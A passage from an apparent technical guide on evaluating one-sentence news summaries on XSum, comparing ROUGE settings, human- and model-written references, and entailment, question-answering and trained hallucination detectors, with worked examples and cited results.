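| Daily Mail | 40.68 / 18.36 / 37.25 | 55.12 / 30.55 / 51.24 |
| New York Times | 31.85 / 15.86 / 23.75 | 52.08 / 31.59 / 46.72 |

A ROUGE-1 score of 30 on the Daily Mail articles would be worse than copying the first four sentences. On XSum it is about as good as copying the best sentence in each article, and PTGEN, with 30.01, was at that level. BERTS2S was well above it. The fine-tuned GPT model was below it but still ahead of the first-sentence baseline. (The baselines come from the full test set and the models' scores from a sample of 500 articles, so small differences mean nothing.)

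The ROUGE-2 baselines are especially low because few of the reference's word pairs occur in the article. The summarisation model PEGASUS ranks first, with a ROUGE-2 score of 23.2, on Papers With Code 2's *Extreme Summarization on GEM-XSum*, a leaderboard for another benchmark's edition of the dataset. Useful ROUGE-2 scores on XSum therefore lie roughly between 9 and 23, and a difference of two or three points is a large part of that range.

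These baselines are averages, so they don't work as a test for a single sentence. The sunbathing summary scores 11.1, below the average for copying the first sentence, but the first sentence of the beach article doesn't mention a plane.

### The same sentences in different software

Several programs are called "ROUGE", and their default settings differ. Stemming is the easiest setting to check by hand. Without it, the PTGEN summary loses its three approximate matches and the paraphrase loses "mayor", while the BERTS2S summary keeps all its matches because they are exact.

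| Summary | ROUGE-1 with stemming | ROUGE-1 without | ROUGE-L with stemming | ROUGE-L without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTS2S (correct) | 66.7 | 66.7 | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| PTGEN (false) | 45.7 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 17.1 |
| Constructed paraphrase (correct) | 25.0 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Turning off stemming lowers PTGEN's ROUGE-1 score by 17 points. It also reverses the ROUGE-L order of the two weaker summaries, so the true paraphrase now scores higher than the false claim. This improvement is luck, because stemming is a reasonable idea and, on another article, could just as well help a true summary that has "elected" where the BBC has "election".

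Tokenisation, the step that divides a sentence into words, has a smaller effect. The fine-tuned GPT model's summary of the same article contains the words "Goldwin's" and "Labour's". You get its published ROUGE-1 score of 42.4 only if the software splits both at the apostrophe, which makes the summary 17 words long instead of 15. Leaving them whole would give 45.2.

The choice between recall and F1 matters more. On recall alone, as in Lin's original formula, BERTS2S scores 56.3 and PTGEN scores 50.0. The gap between the correct summary and the false one shrinks from 21 points under F1 to about 6, mostly because PTGEN's sentence is longer.

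Differences this large only partly average out over a whole test set. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing the sentences that describe earlier work in scientific papers, reports that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose by about 3 points when its developers replaced the Hugging Face version of ROUGE with a package called files2rouge. They traced the increase to preprocessing. Unlike the Hugging Face version, files2rouge stems words by default. Tokenisation and the removal of common words also affected the scores.

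*Macquarie University at BioASQ 6b* (2018), a study of biomedical question answering, also found that a Python replacement for Lin's original Perl program generally gave lower ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) tried to reproduce the published scores of several summarisation models and mostly succeeded, but a few results differed by as much as 3 points. Some of the difference may come from rerunning the models rather than from the scoring.

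None of these three studies used XSum, but XSum summaries are scored with the same software, and a 3-point difference would matter there. In Maynez and colleagues' results, PTGEN, TConvS2S and TranS2S are only 2.3 ROUGE-1 points apart. If one paper had tested PTGEN with stemming and another TranS2S without it, a reader comparing the two scores could easily have been wrong about which model was better.

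BERTScore has more settings than ROUGE, including the language model, the layer that supplies the vectors, the weighting of rare words and the rescaling, but its software produces a code that records them. The code in *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization*, for instance, specifies a DeBERTa model, layer 40, no extra weight for rare words, and rescaled scores. Authors who use ROUGE have to report the package, its version and the stemming option themselves. A score published without these details can safely be compared only with other scores in the same paper.

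### Which version the evaluation suites report

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a suite that runs many models through the same tests, scores the overall quality of XSum summaries with ROUGE-2 and BERTScore, and measures faithfulness and copying separately. Papers With Code 2 ranks models on its XSum leaderboard by ROUGE-2. Wizwand's *Text Summarization on XSUM*, a collection of published results, has entries from May 2026 that report ROUGE-L alongside three other measures.

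ROUGE-2 is the strictest of the three. Unrelated sentences often share "the" and "for" but rarely two words in a row, so common words add less noise to ROUGE-2 than to ROUGE-1. Its weakness on XSum is that a 23-word reference has only 22 pairs to match, and reordering one phrase can break several of them. In Lin's comparison, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L matched human judgements better than ROUGE-2 did for summaries of about ten words.

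The choice of ROUGE version can change which of two close models ranks higher. In Maynez and colleagues' results, TranS2S beats TConvS2S on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and BERTScore but loses to it on ROUGE-L. The differences between these two models are not statistically significant, so neither ranking means much, but a paper that reported only one of these scores would have hidden the disagreement. The software calculates all three ROUGE versions in one run, so there is little reason to leave any out.

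### When a reference-based grader is useful

Despite these faults, people still use these scores, mainly because they take few resources to compute. Once the references exist, ROUGE can score the whole XSum test set on an ordinary computer after every change to a model. It is also repeatable, since the same summaries, references and settings give the same score each time, whereas human ratings can vary.

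ROUGE also detects copying from the article, which a faithfulness check misses. Maynez and colleagues therefore recommend pairing such a check with a reference-based score. On XSum, a model that copied each article's first sentence would score about 16 on ROUGE-1, low enough to reveal the copying.

The scores are most informative when all the competing models write in the style of the references. PTGEN, TConvS2S, TranS2S and BERTS2S all learned that style from the same BBC sentences. For example, all four wrote "has been" in their Goldsmith summaries, which matched part of the BBC's stock phrase "it has been announced" and was PTGEN's only matching word pair. Because the models shared these habits, such matches gave none of them much of an advantage, and the clear lead of BERTS2S probably reflects a real difference in content. The human annotators also found its summaries faithful most often.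 However, they ranked the other three in the reverse of their ROUGE-1 order, so even here ROUGE was a poor guide to small differences.

A model not trained on XSum doesn't have those habits. Suppose it wrote "Conservatives pick Zac Goldsmith as candidate for London mayor", another constructed example. This is a good summary, and it names the party, which BERTS2S left out. Its scores are 48.0, 17.4 and 32.0. These are far below BERTS2S's scores, and its ROUGE-1 score is only 2.3 points above that of PTGEN's summary, which invented a UKIP leader. So part of any ROUGE gap between a fine-tuned model and a prompted one is due to style.

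Similar scores can also mislead. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for models that read very long texts, compared summaries by GPT-4o and by Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Their ROUGE scores were about the same, but GPT-4o was clearly ahead when a language model compared the summaries with the references. HELMET's summaries are longer than XSum's, and language model judges have their own biases, but the result suggests that equal ROUGE scores may not mean a small model is as good as a large one.

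## Improve or replace the reference summaries

Every score in the previous section compares a model's sentence with the BBC's reference sentence, which often contains facts that the rest of the article lacks. A better formula can't fix this, so researchers have tried to fix it by paying people to write new references, generating references with large language models, and collecting several for each article. They judge each change mainly by whether it brings the grader's ranking of models closer to people's rankings.

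### Measuring agreement with people

System-level correlation measures how closely two rankings of the same models agree. The studies below use Kendall's tau, which takes every possible pair of models and checks whether the grader and the human raters put the same one ahead. Leaving ties aside:

tau = (pairs on which they agree − pairs on which they disagree) ÷ (all pairs)

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

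The four models from Maynez and colleagues' hallucination study make a convenient example:

| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Summaries rated faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTS2S | 38.42 | 31.27 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S | 32.28 | 24.65 | 20.7 |
| TConvS2S | 30.89 | 25.80 | 21.5 |
| PTGEN | 30.01 | 23.76 | 24.7 |

Four models make six pairs. ROUGE-1 and the annotators both rank BERTS2S above the other three models, so their rankings match on three pairs. They differ on the other three, which gives a tau of (3 − 3) ÷ 6 = 0. ROUGE-L also ranks TConvS2S above TranS2S, as the annotators do, which raises tau to (4 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.33.

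That whole increase comes from one pair of models with nearly equal scores, so a tau based on four models is very rough. Tau also ignores the size of the gaps, so BERTS2S's lead of six ROUGE-1 points over TranS2S counts the same as TConvS2S's lead of less than one point over PTGEN.

### What goes wrong with the BBC's sentences

Zhang and colleagues had human ratings for 17 model set-ups on XSum, which make 136 pairs. They compared these ratings with the scores from several metrics, using the BBC sentences as references. The table gives tau for three of them:

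| Metric | Faithfulness | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −0.27 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| BERTScore | −0.23 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| BLEURT | −0.08 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

A tau of −0.27 means that ROUGE-L ranked the more faithful of two models higher only about 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. It ranked the more relevant model higher about 65% of the time and the more coherent one higher about 85% of the time.

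BERTScore gives credit for paraphrase but did no better than ROUGE-L on relevance and hardly better on faithfulness, so differences in wording can't be the main problem. On CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-L had a tau of 0.54 with faithfulness and 0.72 with relevance. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these metrics agree with people best on the qualities that the references have. Raters had found the XSum references coherent but mostly unfaithful.

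The ratings suggest how this happens. A 52.4B model from Cohere, given five XSum examples, scored 4.79 for coherence but only 0.63 for faithfulness. The instruction-tuned 6.7B GPT-3, given no examples, scored 4.27 and 0.96. The Cohere model had presumably picked up the BBC's style from the examples, including its habit of adding names and dates, which raises similarity scores. Across all 17 set-ups, the raters' rankings for coherence and faithfulness have a tau of only about −0.09, calculated from the published averages, so even a grader that ranked the models perfectly for coherence would be useless for ranking them by faithfulness.

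### Hiring writers

To get better references, Zhang and colleagues recruited six freelance writers through Upwork, choosing them after a trial round of five articles. Three writers summarised each of 50 XSum articles and 50 CNN/Daily Mail articles, producing 150 new references for each dataset. The researchers asked for summaries of about 50 words, written as if for a newsletter that updates readers on the news. In a pilot, they had set a number of sentences instead, but the summaries varied too much in length.

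The writers read the complete XSum articles, including the opening sentence that the dataset removes, so they could use a full name or a year that appeared only there. Raters scored a sample of 100 new summaries from the two datasets at 0.93 for faithfulness and 4.26 for relevance. The original references averaged 0.64 and 3.45.

With the new references, ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness on XSum changed from negative to much more positive. ROUGE-L still doesn't compare summaries with the article. The correlation probably improved because the new references contain few invented details, so a model that adds them no longer gains matches.

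Zhang and colleagues call this an initial study, and they tested only ROUGE-L against faithfulness. Their references are also about twice as long as the BBC's, which would give models that write long sentences an advantage unless the researcher controls for length. For example, if a 20-word summary matches 20 words of a 50-word reference in order, its precision is 1 but its recall is 0.4, for an F1 of 0.57. A 30-word summary that matches just as well gets 0.75.

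Hiring writers is also expensive. These writers earned $4 per article and spent 12 to 15 minutes on each. At those rates, writing one new reference for each of the 11,334 test articles would cost about $45,000 and take well over 2,000 hours.

### Having a large model write the references

A large language model can write hundreds of references in a few hours, so Xu and colleagues used two, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Llama2-70B-Chat, to write the references for their study of small models. They took 500 articles from each of four news datasets, including XSum, and had both models summarise every article in two sentences. Each small model's final score was the average of its scores against the two sets of references.

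Before relying on this method, they tested it on the human ratings that Zhang and colleagues had collected. The models under test and the ratings stayed the same, and only the references changed. For XSum, the tau values were:

| Metric | References | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | BBC | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| ROUGE-L | Qwen1.5-72B | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-L | Llama2-70B | 0.63 | 0.37 |
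| BERTScore | BBC | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| BERTScore | Qwen1.5-72B | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| BERTScore | Llama2-70B | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| BLEURT | BBC | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| BLEURT | Qwen1.5-72B | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| BLEURT | Llama2-70B | 0.71 | 0.47 |

(The figures for the BBC references differ slightly from Zhang and colleagues', perhaps because of different scoring software.)

With the BBC's sentences as references, ROUGE-L ranked 86 of the 136 pairs of models in the same order as the raters did for relevance. Switching to Qwen's references raised that number to 116, but lowered the number for coherence from 114 to 102.

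The fall in correlation with coherence seems to be specific to XSum, since the same change raised ROUGE-L's tau with coherence from 0.42 to 0.56 on CNN/Daily Mail. On XSum, scoring against the BBC references had favoured models that imitated the BBC's polished style, which raters also found the most coherent. Qwen's references don't share that style. The change is still a good trade for most purposes, because incoherent one-sentence summaries are now rare and irrelevant ones matter more.

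The comparison does not cover faithfulness, which Xu and colleagues measured with a separate program that reads the article. It is therefore unclear whether model-written references would also fix the negative correlation of −0.27.

They also ran a small human evaluation. Six annotators rated five small models for relevance on 20 BBC articles from 2024, and BERTScore put the models in the same order as the average ratings, a tau of 1. A perfect tau was easier to reach here because five models make only ten pairs and most of the models had average ratings that were far apart. The top two, Llama3.2-3B-Ins and Phi3-Mini, differed by just 0.03 on the five-point scale, and the annotators split three to three on which they preferred.

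### When the reference model makes a mistake

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model-written reference may be wrong, and that a small model that makes the same mistake would then score too high. Suppose a reference model misread the Goldsmith article and wrote "Zac Goldsmith has been elected mayor of London". A small model that wrote the same sentence would score 100 on ROUGE-1, while the correct summary "Zac Goldsmith has been picked to run for mayor of London" would score 73.7.

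Averaging over two reference models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the other model correctly wrote "Zac Goldsmith will run for mayor of London", the false summary would score 62.5 against that reference and the true one would score 73.7. The false summary would still have the higher average, 81.3 compared with 73.7. If both reference summaries contained the same error, averaging would not help.

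Xu and colleagues used two reference models partly because models from the same family may write alike. On XSum, Phi3-Mini ranked first among the small models with Qwen's references, while Llama3.2-3B-Ins ranked first with Llama's. The gaps were under 0.3 BERTScore points, so the change in ranking could be due to chance, but a study with only one reference model would have reported only one of the two winners.

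Evidence of such favouritism is stronger in machine translation. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, then score all three models' translations of them into English. On average, each model ranked itself first. Even when an independent metric scored the translations, each model tended to do better on its own texts. The study did not test summaries, and the effect was hard to measure in widely used languages, so its results are only a reason for caution with English news.

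A small model can also learn the reference model's style directly. In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained BART, which has about 350M parameters, to imitate summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Scored against GPT-4's summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles, BART got 63.22 on ROUGE-1, almost the same as GPT-3.5's 63.43, and scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 on ROUGE-2.

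The researchers compared the two models' summaries of 50 articles themselves and preferred GPT-3.5's overall for 32 articles and BART's for 15, with three ties. They agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, so these counts are imprecise, but the gap is large enough to suggest that ROUGE scores overstated the quality of BART's imitation. Training BART to imitate GPT-3.5 still helped, since a BART trained on the original references won or tied only two of its 50 comparisons with GPT-3.5.

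### Using several references

A single reference is one person's or one model's choice of words and facts. *References Matter* tested how much that choice affects a metric's ranking of models. For each article in a dataset, the researchers picked one human-written reference at random, then scored and ranked all the models. They did this 100 times and calculated tau between the rankings. This tau measures only how stable a metric's ranking is when the references change, because the test used no human ratings.

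On SummEval, which has 100 news articles with 11 references each, the ranking of 20 models changed with the choice of references. The average Kendall's tau between rankings from different reference sets was 0.51 for ROUGE-1, 0.63 for ROUGE-L, 0.79 for BERTScore and 0.86 for BLEURT. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so two equally reasonable sets of references would order about 35 pairs differently with ROUGE-L and about 13 with BLEURT.

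XSum has the same weakness in principle, but its size should help. When the study ranked the same four language models on all three of its datasets, ROUGE-L's average tau was 0.33 on GUMSum (48 texts), 0.59 on SummEval (100 texts) and 0.98 on DUC2004 (489 texts). The researchers attribute the stability on DUC2004 to its very short summaries, but the larger number of texts probably contributed, because lucky and unlucky references cancel out. If so, a ranking based on all 11,334 XSum test articles should be fairly stable, while one based on 50 or 100 articles may not be. A larger sample won't fix faults that most of the references share, such as the BBC's missing facts.

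Using several references per article also makes rankings more stable. ROUGE can then take either the highest score across the references or the average. On SummEval, ROUGE using the highest score needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore with one, whereas ROUGE-L using the average overtook BERTScore once there were more than three.

Stable rankings can still be wrong, so the researchers also compared individual metric scores with human ratings. Adding references increased the agreement on SummEval, where the rated summaries came from older models. It made no difference or slightly reduced the agreement on GUMSum, where the rated summaries came from recent language models. The recent models' summaries were all good, so there were few differences in quality for a metric to detect.

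A cheaper way to get several references is to reword the existing one. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (Tang, Lu et al., 2023) gave GPT-3.5 ten different instructions for rewording each reference, such as to use synonyms or change the sentence structure. It then scored each summary against the original and the ten new versions and kept the best score. This raised the metrics' correlation with human ratings on SummEval.

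The Tory paraphrase from the previous section shows why adding reworded references can work. It scored 25.0 on ROUGE-1 against the BBC's sentence, below the 45.7 of PTGEN's false summary about a UKIP leader. If one reworded reference read "The Tories have picked Zac Goldsmith to run for London mayor in 2016", the paraphrase would score 55.2 and PTGEN's summary would still score at most 45.7, so the true summary would rank higher.

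But rewording keeps the meaning of the original, including its unsupported facts. The year 2016, which is missing from the source article, would probably appear in most of the new versions. Rewording can also introduce errors. One of Tang and colleagues' ten instructions is to change the tense, which could turn a report that Goldsmith will contest an election into one that he already has. A second GPT-3.5 model judged that about one in 20 rewordings did not keep the original meaning (94.6% did).

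### Do people or models write better references?

The BBC sentences that XSum uses as reference summaries are a poor measure of how well people can summarise, because nobody wrote them to summarise the text they are paired with. In Zhang and colleagues' study, summaries from the instruction-tuned 175B GPT-3 easily beat these references but only matched summaries by freelance writers.

*Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) found that human evaluators preferred summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to human-written references on several kinds of summarisation. Xu and colleagues cite a preference of up to 84% from this study as a reason to use model-written references.

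*References Matter* found a smaller difference on GUMSum, whose summaries are one sentence long, like XSum's. Three master's students rated the human summaries 4.22 for relevance and 4.48 for consistency with the text, and Claude 3.5's summaries 4.26 and 4.48. The human writers followed detailed guidelines, which may be why their summaries did better than the BBC's sentences do on XSum.

The strongest evidence for human writers comes from *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu et al., June 2026), which compares human summaries with those of five recent models. Three raters read each of 1,820 samples without knowing who or what had written the summaries. They ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. On five-point scales for informativeness and faithfulness, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on average.

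The models may have seen the published references in training, which could have affected their summaries. Liu and colleagues therefore had people write 120 new summaries without AI tools, and the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset.

Their five datasets cover Chinese web novels, research papers rewritten as news, groups of news articles about the same event, recorded scientific talks and European Union laws, but not XSum. Most of these sources are much longer than an XSum article, and their summaries can include many more points. A person who has understood a whole novel may choose its important events better than a model. In a short news story, the main event is usually obvious, and a one-sentence summary has room for little else. People's advantage over models could therefore be much smaller on XSum, or absent.

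The references also differ. The European Union's official summaries, for instance, are written to summarise laws, whereas the BBC's sentences were written to introduce articles. The 2026 result therefore doesn't justify going back to the BBC's sentences. It does suggest that new human-written summaries could still be better references than model-written ones, but testing that on XSum would require new summaries from both people and models, scored by the same raters.

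Automatic judges can't easily settle the question either. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that language-model judges prefer model-written summaries to human ones, especially when the two share few words. Yet the judge models in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* preferred the human summaries, even more strongly than the human raters did. The different datasets and prompts may explain the conflict.

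Another advantage of human references is variety, since *References Matter* found that summaries by different people vary more than summaries by different models. People also copy less from the article. In Zhang and colleagues' 50-word summaries, copied stretches averaged 12.1 words for the instruction-tuned GPT-3 and 2.07 for the writers. If GPT-3's summaries were the references, ROUGE would therefore reward a small model for copying the same passages.

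A sensible compromise for grading relevance on XSum is to use references from two or more models unrelated to those under test, and to have people write new ones for a sample of perhaps 100 articles. If the models rank in the same order with both sets of references, the ranking probably doesn't depend on who wrote them. Whoever writes a reference should see only the text that the models under test see, and somebody should check the reference against that text before using it.

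## Check the summary against the article

Source-based graders check the model's summary for anything the article doesn't support, without using the reference summary. Maynez and colleagues' annotators did the same check by hand. Some graders use a general model of what one text implies about another, some answer the same questions from both texts and compare the answers, and some are trained on labelled examples of faithful and unfaithful text.

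### Does the article imply the claim?

A text entails a claim if a reader who accepts the text has to accept the claim. An entailment model takes two texts and gives three probabilities: that the first entails the second, that it contradicts the second, and that it does neither. To grade a summary, researchers use the article as the first text and the summary as the second, and take the probability of entailment as the score.

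These models usually learn from pairs of single sentences, so a whole article is unlike their training data. *Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025), a survey of faithfulness graders, describes a method called SummaC that avoids this problem by comparing each summary sentence with one article sentence at a time and combining the scores. An XSum summary has only one sentence, so it helps to split it into separate claims first.

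Take an invented article with three sentences:

1. The council discussed its leisure budget on Tuesday.
2. Councillors voted to close the town's swimming pool in March.
3. Fewer people have used the pool since 2019.

The summary is "The town's pool will shut in spring because it has too few visitors." Claim A is that the pool will shut in spring, and claim B is that low visitor numbers are the reason. An entailment model might give these scores:

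| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Best support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Claim B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A claim needs support from only one place in the article, so the grader keeps the highest score in each row. Claim B scores low because the article mentions falling use but never gives it as the reason for the closure.

The grader then has to combine the two scores. Their average, (0.92 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.61, passes a threshold of 0.5, but their minimum, 0.30, fails. The minimum fits the definition of faithfulness better, since everything in the summary must have support. Averaging also lets high scores for true claims offset a low score for a false one. For example, adding a third claim with a score of 0.95 would raise the average to 0.72 but leave the minimum at 0.30.

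The minimum is more sensitive to the entailment model's mistakes. If the model wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, a faithful summary with two claims fails about 10% of the time and one with ten claims about 40%. XSum summaries rarely contain more than a few claims, so the minimum is a reasonable choice.

Keeping only the best article sentence causes a different problem, because support for a claim can be spread over several sentences. The article about Zac Goldsmith says that "the Richmond Park and North Kingston MP" won 70% of the votes, and it names him elsewhere. The claim "Zac Goldsmith won 70% of the votes" is faithful, but no single sentence entails it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a later method, InFusE, that adds article sentences step by step until it has enough context. But InFusE scored slightly below chance in a 2025 test by Ding and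 colleagues.

### Do the article and the summary give the same answers?

In a question-answering grader, one model reads the summary and writes questions that the summary answers. Another model answers the same questions from the article. The score is the share of questions for which the summary and the article give the same answer. For PTGEN's claim that "Nigel Goldsmith" is the new mayor of London, a question might be "Who is the mayor of London?" The article's answer is Boris Johnson, so the score drops.

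Maynez and colleagues tried this on their 500 XSum articles, with between 708 and 820 questions for each source of summaries. The article gave the same answer as the summary for only 19% to 23% of the questions, and the BBC's reference summaries had the lowest share. A match was also weak evidence that a summary was accurate. One summary made the nonsensical statement that a coal mine in South Yorkshire had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The program asked what type of mine had collapsed, found the answer "coal" in the article and counted a match, without checking whether a mine had collapsed at all.

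Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, trace such failures to the models that write and answer the questions. A vague question tests nothing, and a wrong answer drawn from the article makes a faithful summary look false. They add that the method works best when a program can lift the answers directly from the text, so it suits abstractive summaries poorly. Lamsiyah and colleagues are more favourable, calling question-answering graders the most effective tools for this job and citing later versions that write better questions. Those versions show the user which fact failed, but they need several model runs per summary.

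### Which scores agree with human annotators?

Maynez and colleagues compared entailment, question answering and the reference-based scores on the same summaries. Their entailment model was BERT-Large, fine-tuned on a general collection of sentence pairs rather than on summaries. They compared scores with labels for individual summaries using Spearman's correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The system-level tau in the previous section compared whole models.

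| Score | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

Entailment scores correlated more than twice as strongly with the annotators' faithfulness labels as any reference-based score did, but the correlation was still only moderate (0.431). Their correlation with factuality was weaker, as one would expect, because the program can't look anything up outside the article.

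Entailment also ranked the four models better than ROUGE-1 did. The share of summaries classified as entailed by their articles was 41.8% for BERTS2S, 38.4% for PTGEN, 34.6% for TranS2S and 29.6% for TConvS2S. This ranking agrees with the annotators' on five of the six pairs of models, a tau of 0.67, compared with 0 for ROUGE-1.

### Training a detector

General sentence pairs don't contain the mistakes that summarisation models typically make, so developers also train detectors on claims paired with source texts and labelled as supported or unsupported. Human labels are scarce, and most of the training data is artificial. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two ways to create it. The FactCC developers altered sentences, for example by swapping a name or adding a negation. The TrueTeacher developers had a large language model label other models' real summaries, then trained a smaller model on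 those labels.

Maynez and colleagues trained their entailment model further on their human labels, then tested it by using it to choose the best of four models' summaries for each article. On its own, BERTS2S produced faithful summaries 26.9% of the time. Choosing with the original entailment model raised this to 31.5%, and choosing with the retrained one raised it to 31.7%. The extra training hardly improved faithfulness, but it recovered some of the similarity to the references that was lost when choosing with the original model. ROUGE-1 was 38.42 for BERTS2S alone, 35.93 with the original entailment model, and 37.31 with the retrained one.

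Newer detectors are larger and can explain their verdicts. For *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a large model write a verdict and an explanation for each training example. They threw out examples with a wrong verdict or an unhelpful explanation and fine-tuned an 8B model on the rest. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the detector for correct verdicts and for explanations that led a weaker model to the right answer. Checking 1,200 samples cost about $0.10 with this detector and $15.30 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. At those rates, one pass over XSum's 11,334 test articles would cost roughly $1 with the detector and $145 with GPT-5.2.

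### Detectors on human-labelled XSum summaries

The labels from Maynez and colleagues' study have become a test for detectors, often under the name XSumFaith. Plain accuracy is misleading on them. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, removed the summaries with inconsistent annotations and found that 92% of the remainder contained non-factual hallucinations. A program that failed every summary would therefore be right at least 92% of the time. Many studies report balanced accuracy instead:

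balanced accuracy = (share of faithful summaries passed + share of unfaithful summaries failed) ÷ 2

*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) reports that a 0.8B version of the detector MiniCheck scored 74.3% on the XSum part of AggreFact, which pools several human-labelled datasets. A program that rejects every summary would score 50%, the same as a coin toss.

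Errors at that rate make models look more alike than they are. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 75% of faithful summaries and 75% of unfaithful ones. If 90% of a model's summaries are faithful, 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 70% of them would pass. If 80% are faithful, 65% would pass, so a ten-point difference in faithfulness would appear as a five-point difference in pass rate.

Si and colleagues tested more detectors on a cleaned version of the AggreFact data, because earlier researchers had found ambiguous and mislabelled items in the original. They used macro-F1, which calculates an F1 score for each of the two verdicts and averages them. Some of their results, out of 100:

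| Detector | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail | Average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 81.5 | 64.4 | 79.2 |
| FaithLens (8B) | 79.0 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.7 | 87.9 | 86.1 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 72.7 | 70.0 | 80.7 |
| AlignScore (355M) | 68.0 | 45.7 | 75.6 |

XSum was the worst of the 12 tests for both FaithLens and GPT-5.2, the detectors with the best averages in this table. But OpenAI's o3-mini, an older and cheaper model than GPT-5.2, did much better on XSum than on CNN/Daily Mail. A detector's average is therefore a poor guide to how well it works on XSum, and anyone using one should check it on a sample of labelled XSum summaries. These scores date from late 2025, so newer models may well do better.

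Some apparent detector errors are really label errors. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two other sets of labelled news summaries, and had two people review cases where the models and the labels disagreed. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on one dataset and 55 of 63 on the other. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors and could see the models' reasons, which may have swayed them. Even so, a detector that scores 80 against imperfect labels may deserve a somewhat higher score.

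### Harder cases and newer summaries

Most human-labelled XSum summaries come from models that are several years old. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 750 summaries of 75 passages from various sources, written by ten newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Annotators marked each suspect stretch of text as unwanted, questionable or benign, and a summary counted as hallucinated if it had an unwanted or questionable stretch. The best hallucination detector reached a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. Most scored between 50% and 60%, including a MiniCheck version at 55.2%.

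These scores are low partly because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose passages on which five popular detectors often disagreed about the summaries. Detectors that disagree can't all be right, and obvious errors, which detectors catch easily, are mostly missing from the test. FaithBench is useful for comparing detectors on difficult cases, but it doesn't give their error rate on ordinary summaries.

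RAGAS, which has GPT-4o check a summary claim by claim, gave the best result. GPT-4o reached only 56.2% when it judged whole summaries. Si and colleagues found almost no benefit from splitting claims in their tests, perhaps because many of their items were already short. XSum summaries are short too, but they often pack a name, a place, an event and a date into one sentence, so splitting them is probably worth trying.

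Ding and colleagues' dataset, VeriGray, includes summaries by GPT-5 and uses passages from FaithBench's collection. With the doubtful sentences left out, GPT-5 detected unfaithful sentences with a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, or 83.6% when it could also consult web pages the annotators had saved. MiniCheck reached only 60.8%, largely because it caught 26% of the unfaithful sentences, while GPT-5 caught 71%. When a small detector finds few hallucinations, it may therefore simply have missed them.

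### Do larger models make better detectors?

GPT-5's lead over MiniCheck suggests that bigger detectors are better. Qi and colleagues tested this with FHSumBench, a set of 1,336 summaries. The detector had to classify each summary as having no hallucination, a true addition or a false addition, and the set is divided roughly evenly among the three.

A program built the set by inserting additions into human-checked summaries from older datasets. In one example, a summary mentions a hospital in Belfast. Adding "a city of the United Kingdom" gives a true statement that is missing from the article, and adding "a city in America" gives a false one. The method produces plenty of examples of each kind, but the additions all have the same grammatical form and are cruder than the errors a modern model would make.

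Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5B to 72B parameters, detection improved with size up to 32B. The 72B model and GPT-4o were not reliably better than the 32B model. GPT-4o's macro-F1 was 0.46 on its own and 0.50 when it could retrieve background facts, compared with 0.32 for random guessing.

The main difficulty was summaries that added true facts missing from the article. Qi and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's mistakes on these summaries. In 19 cases, it had reported no hallucination because it relied on information from its training or treated the added fact as if it were in the article. For example, if a summary adds that Belfast is in the United Kingdom, a large model can overlook that this true fact is not in the article. Retrieving evidence from the article and from outside it, in separate steps, corrected 11 of the 19.

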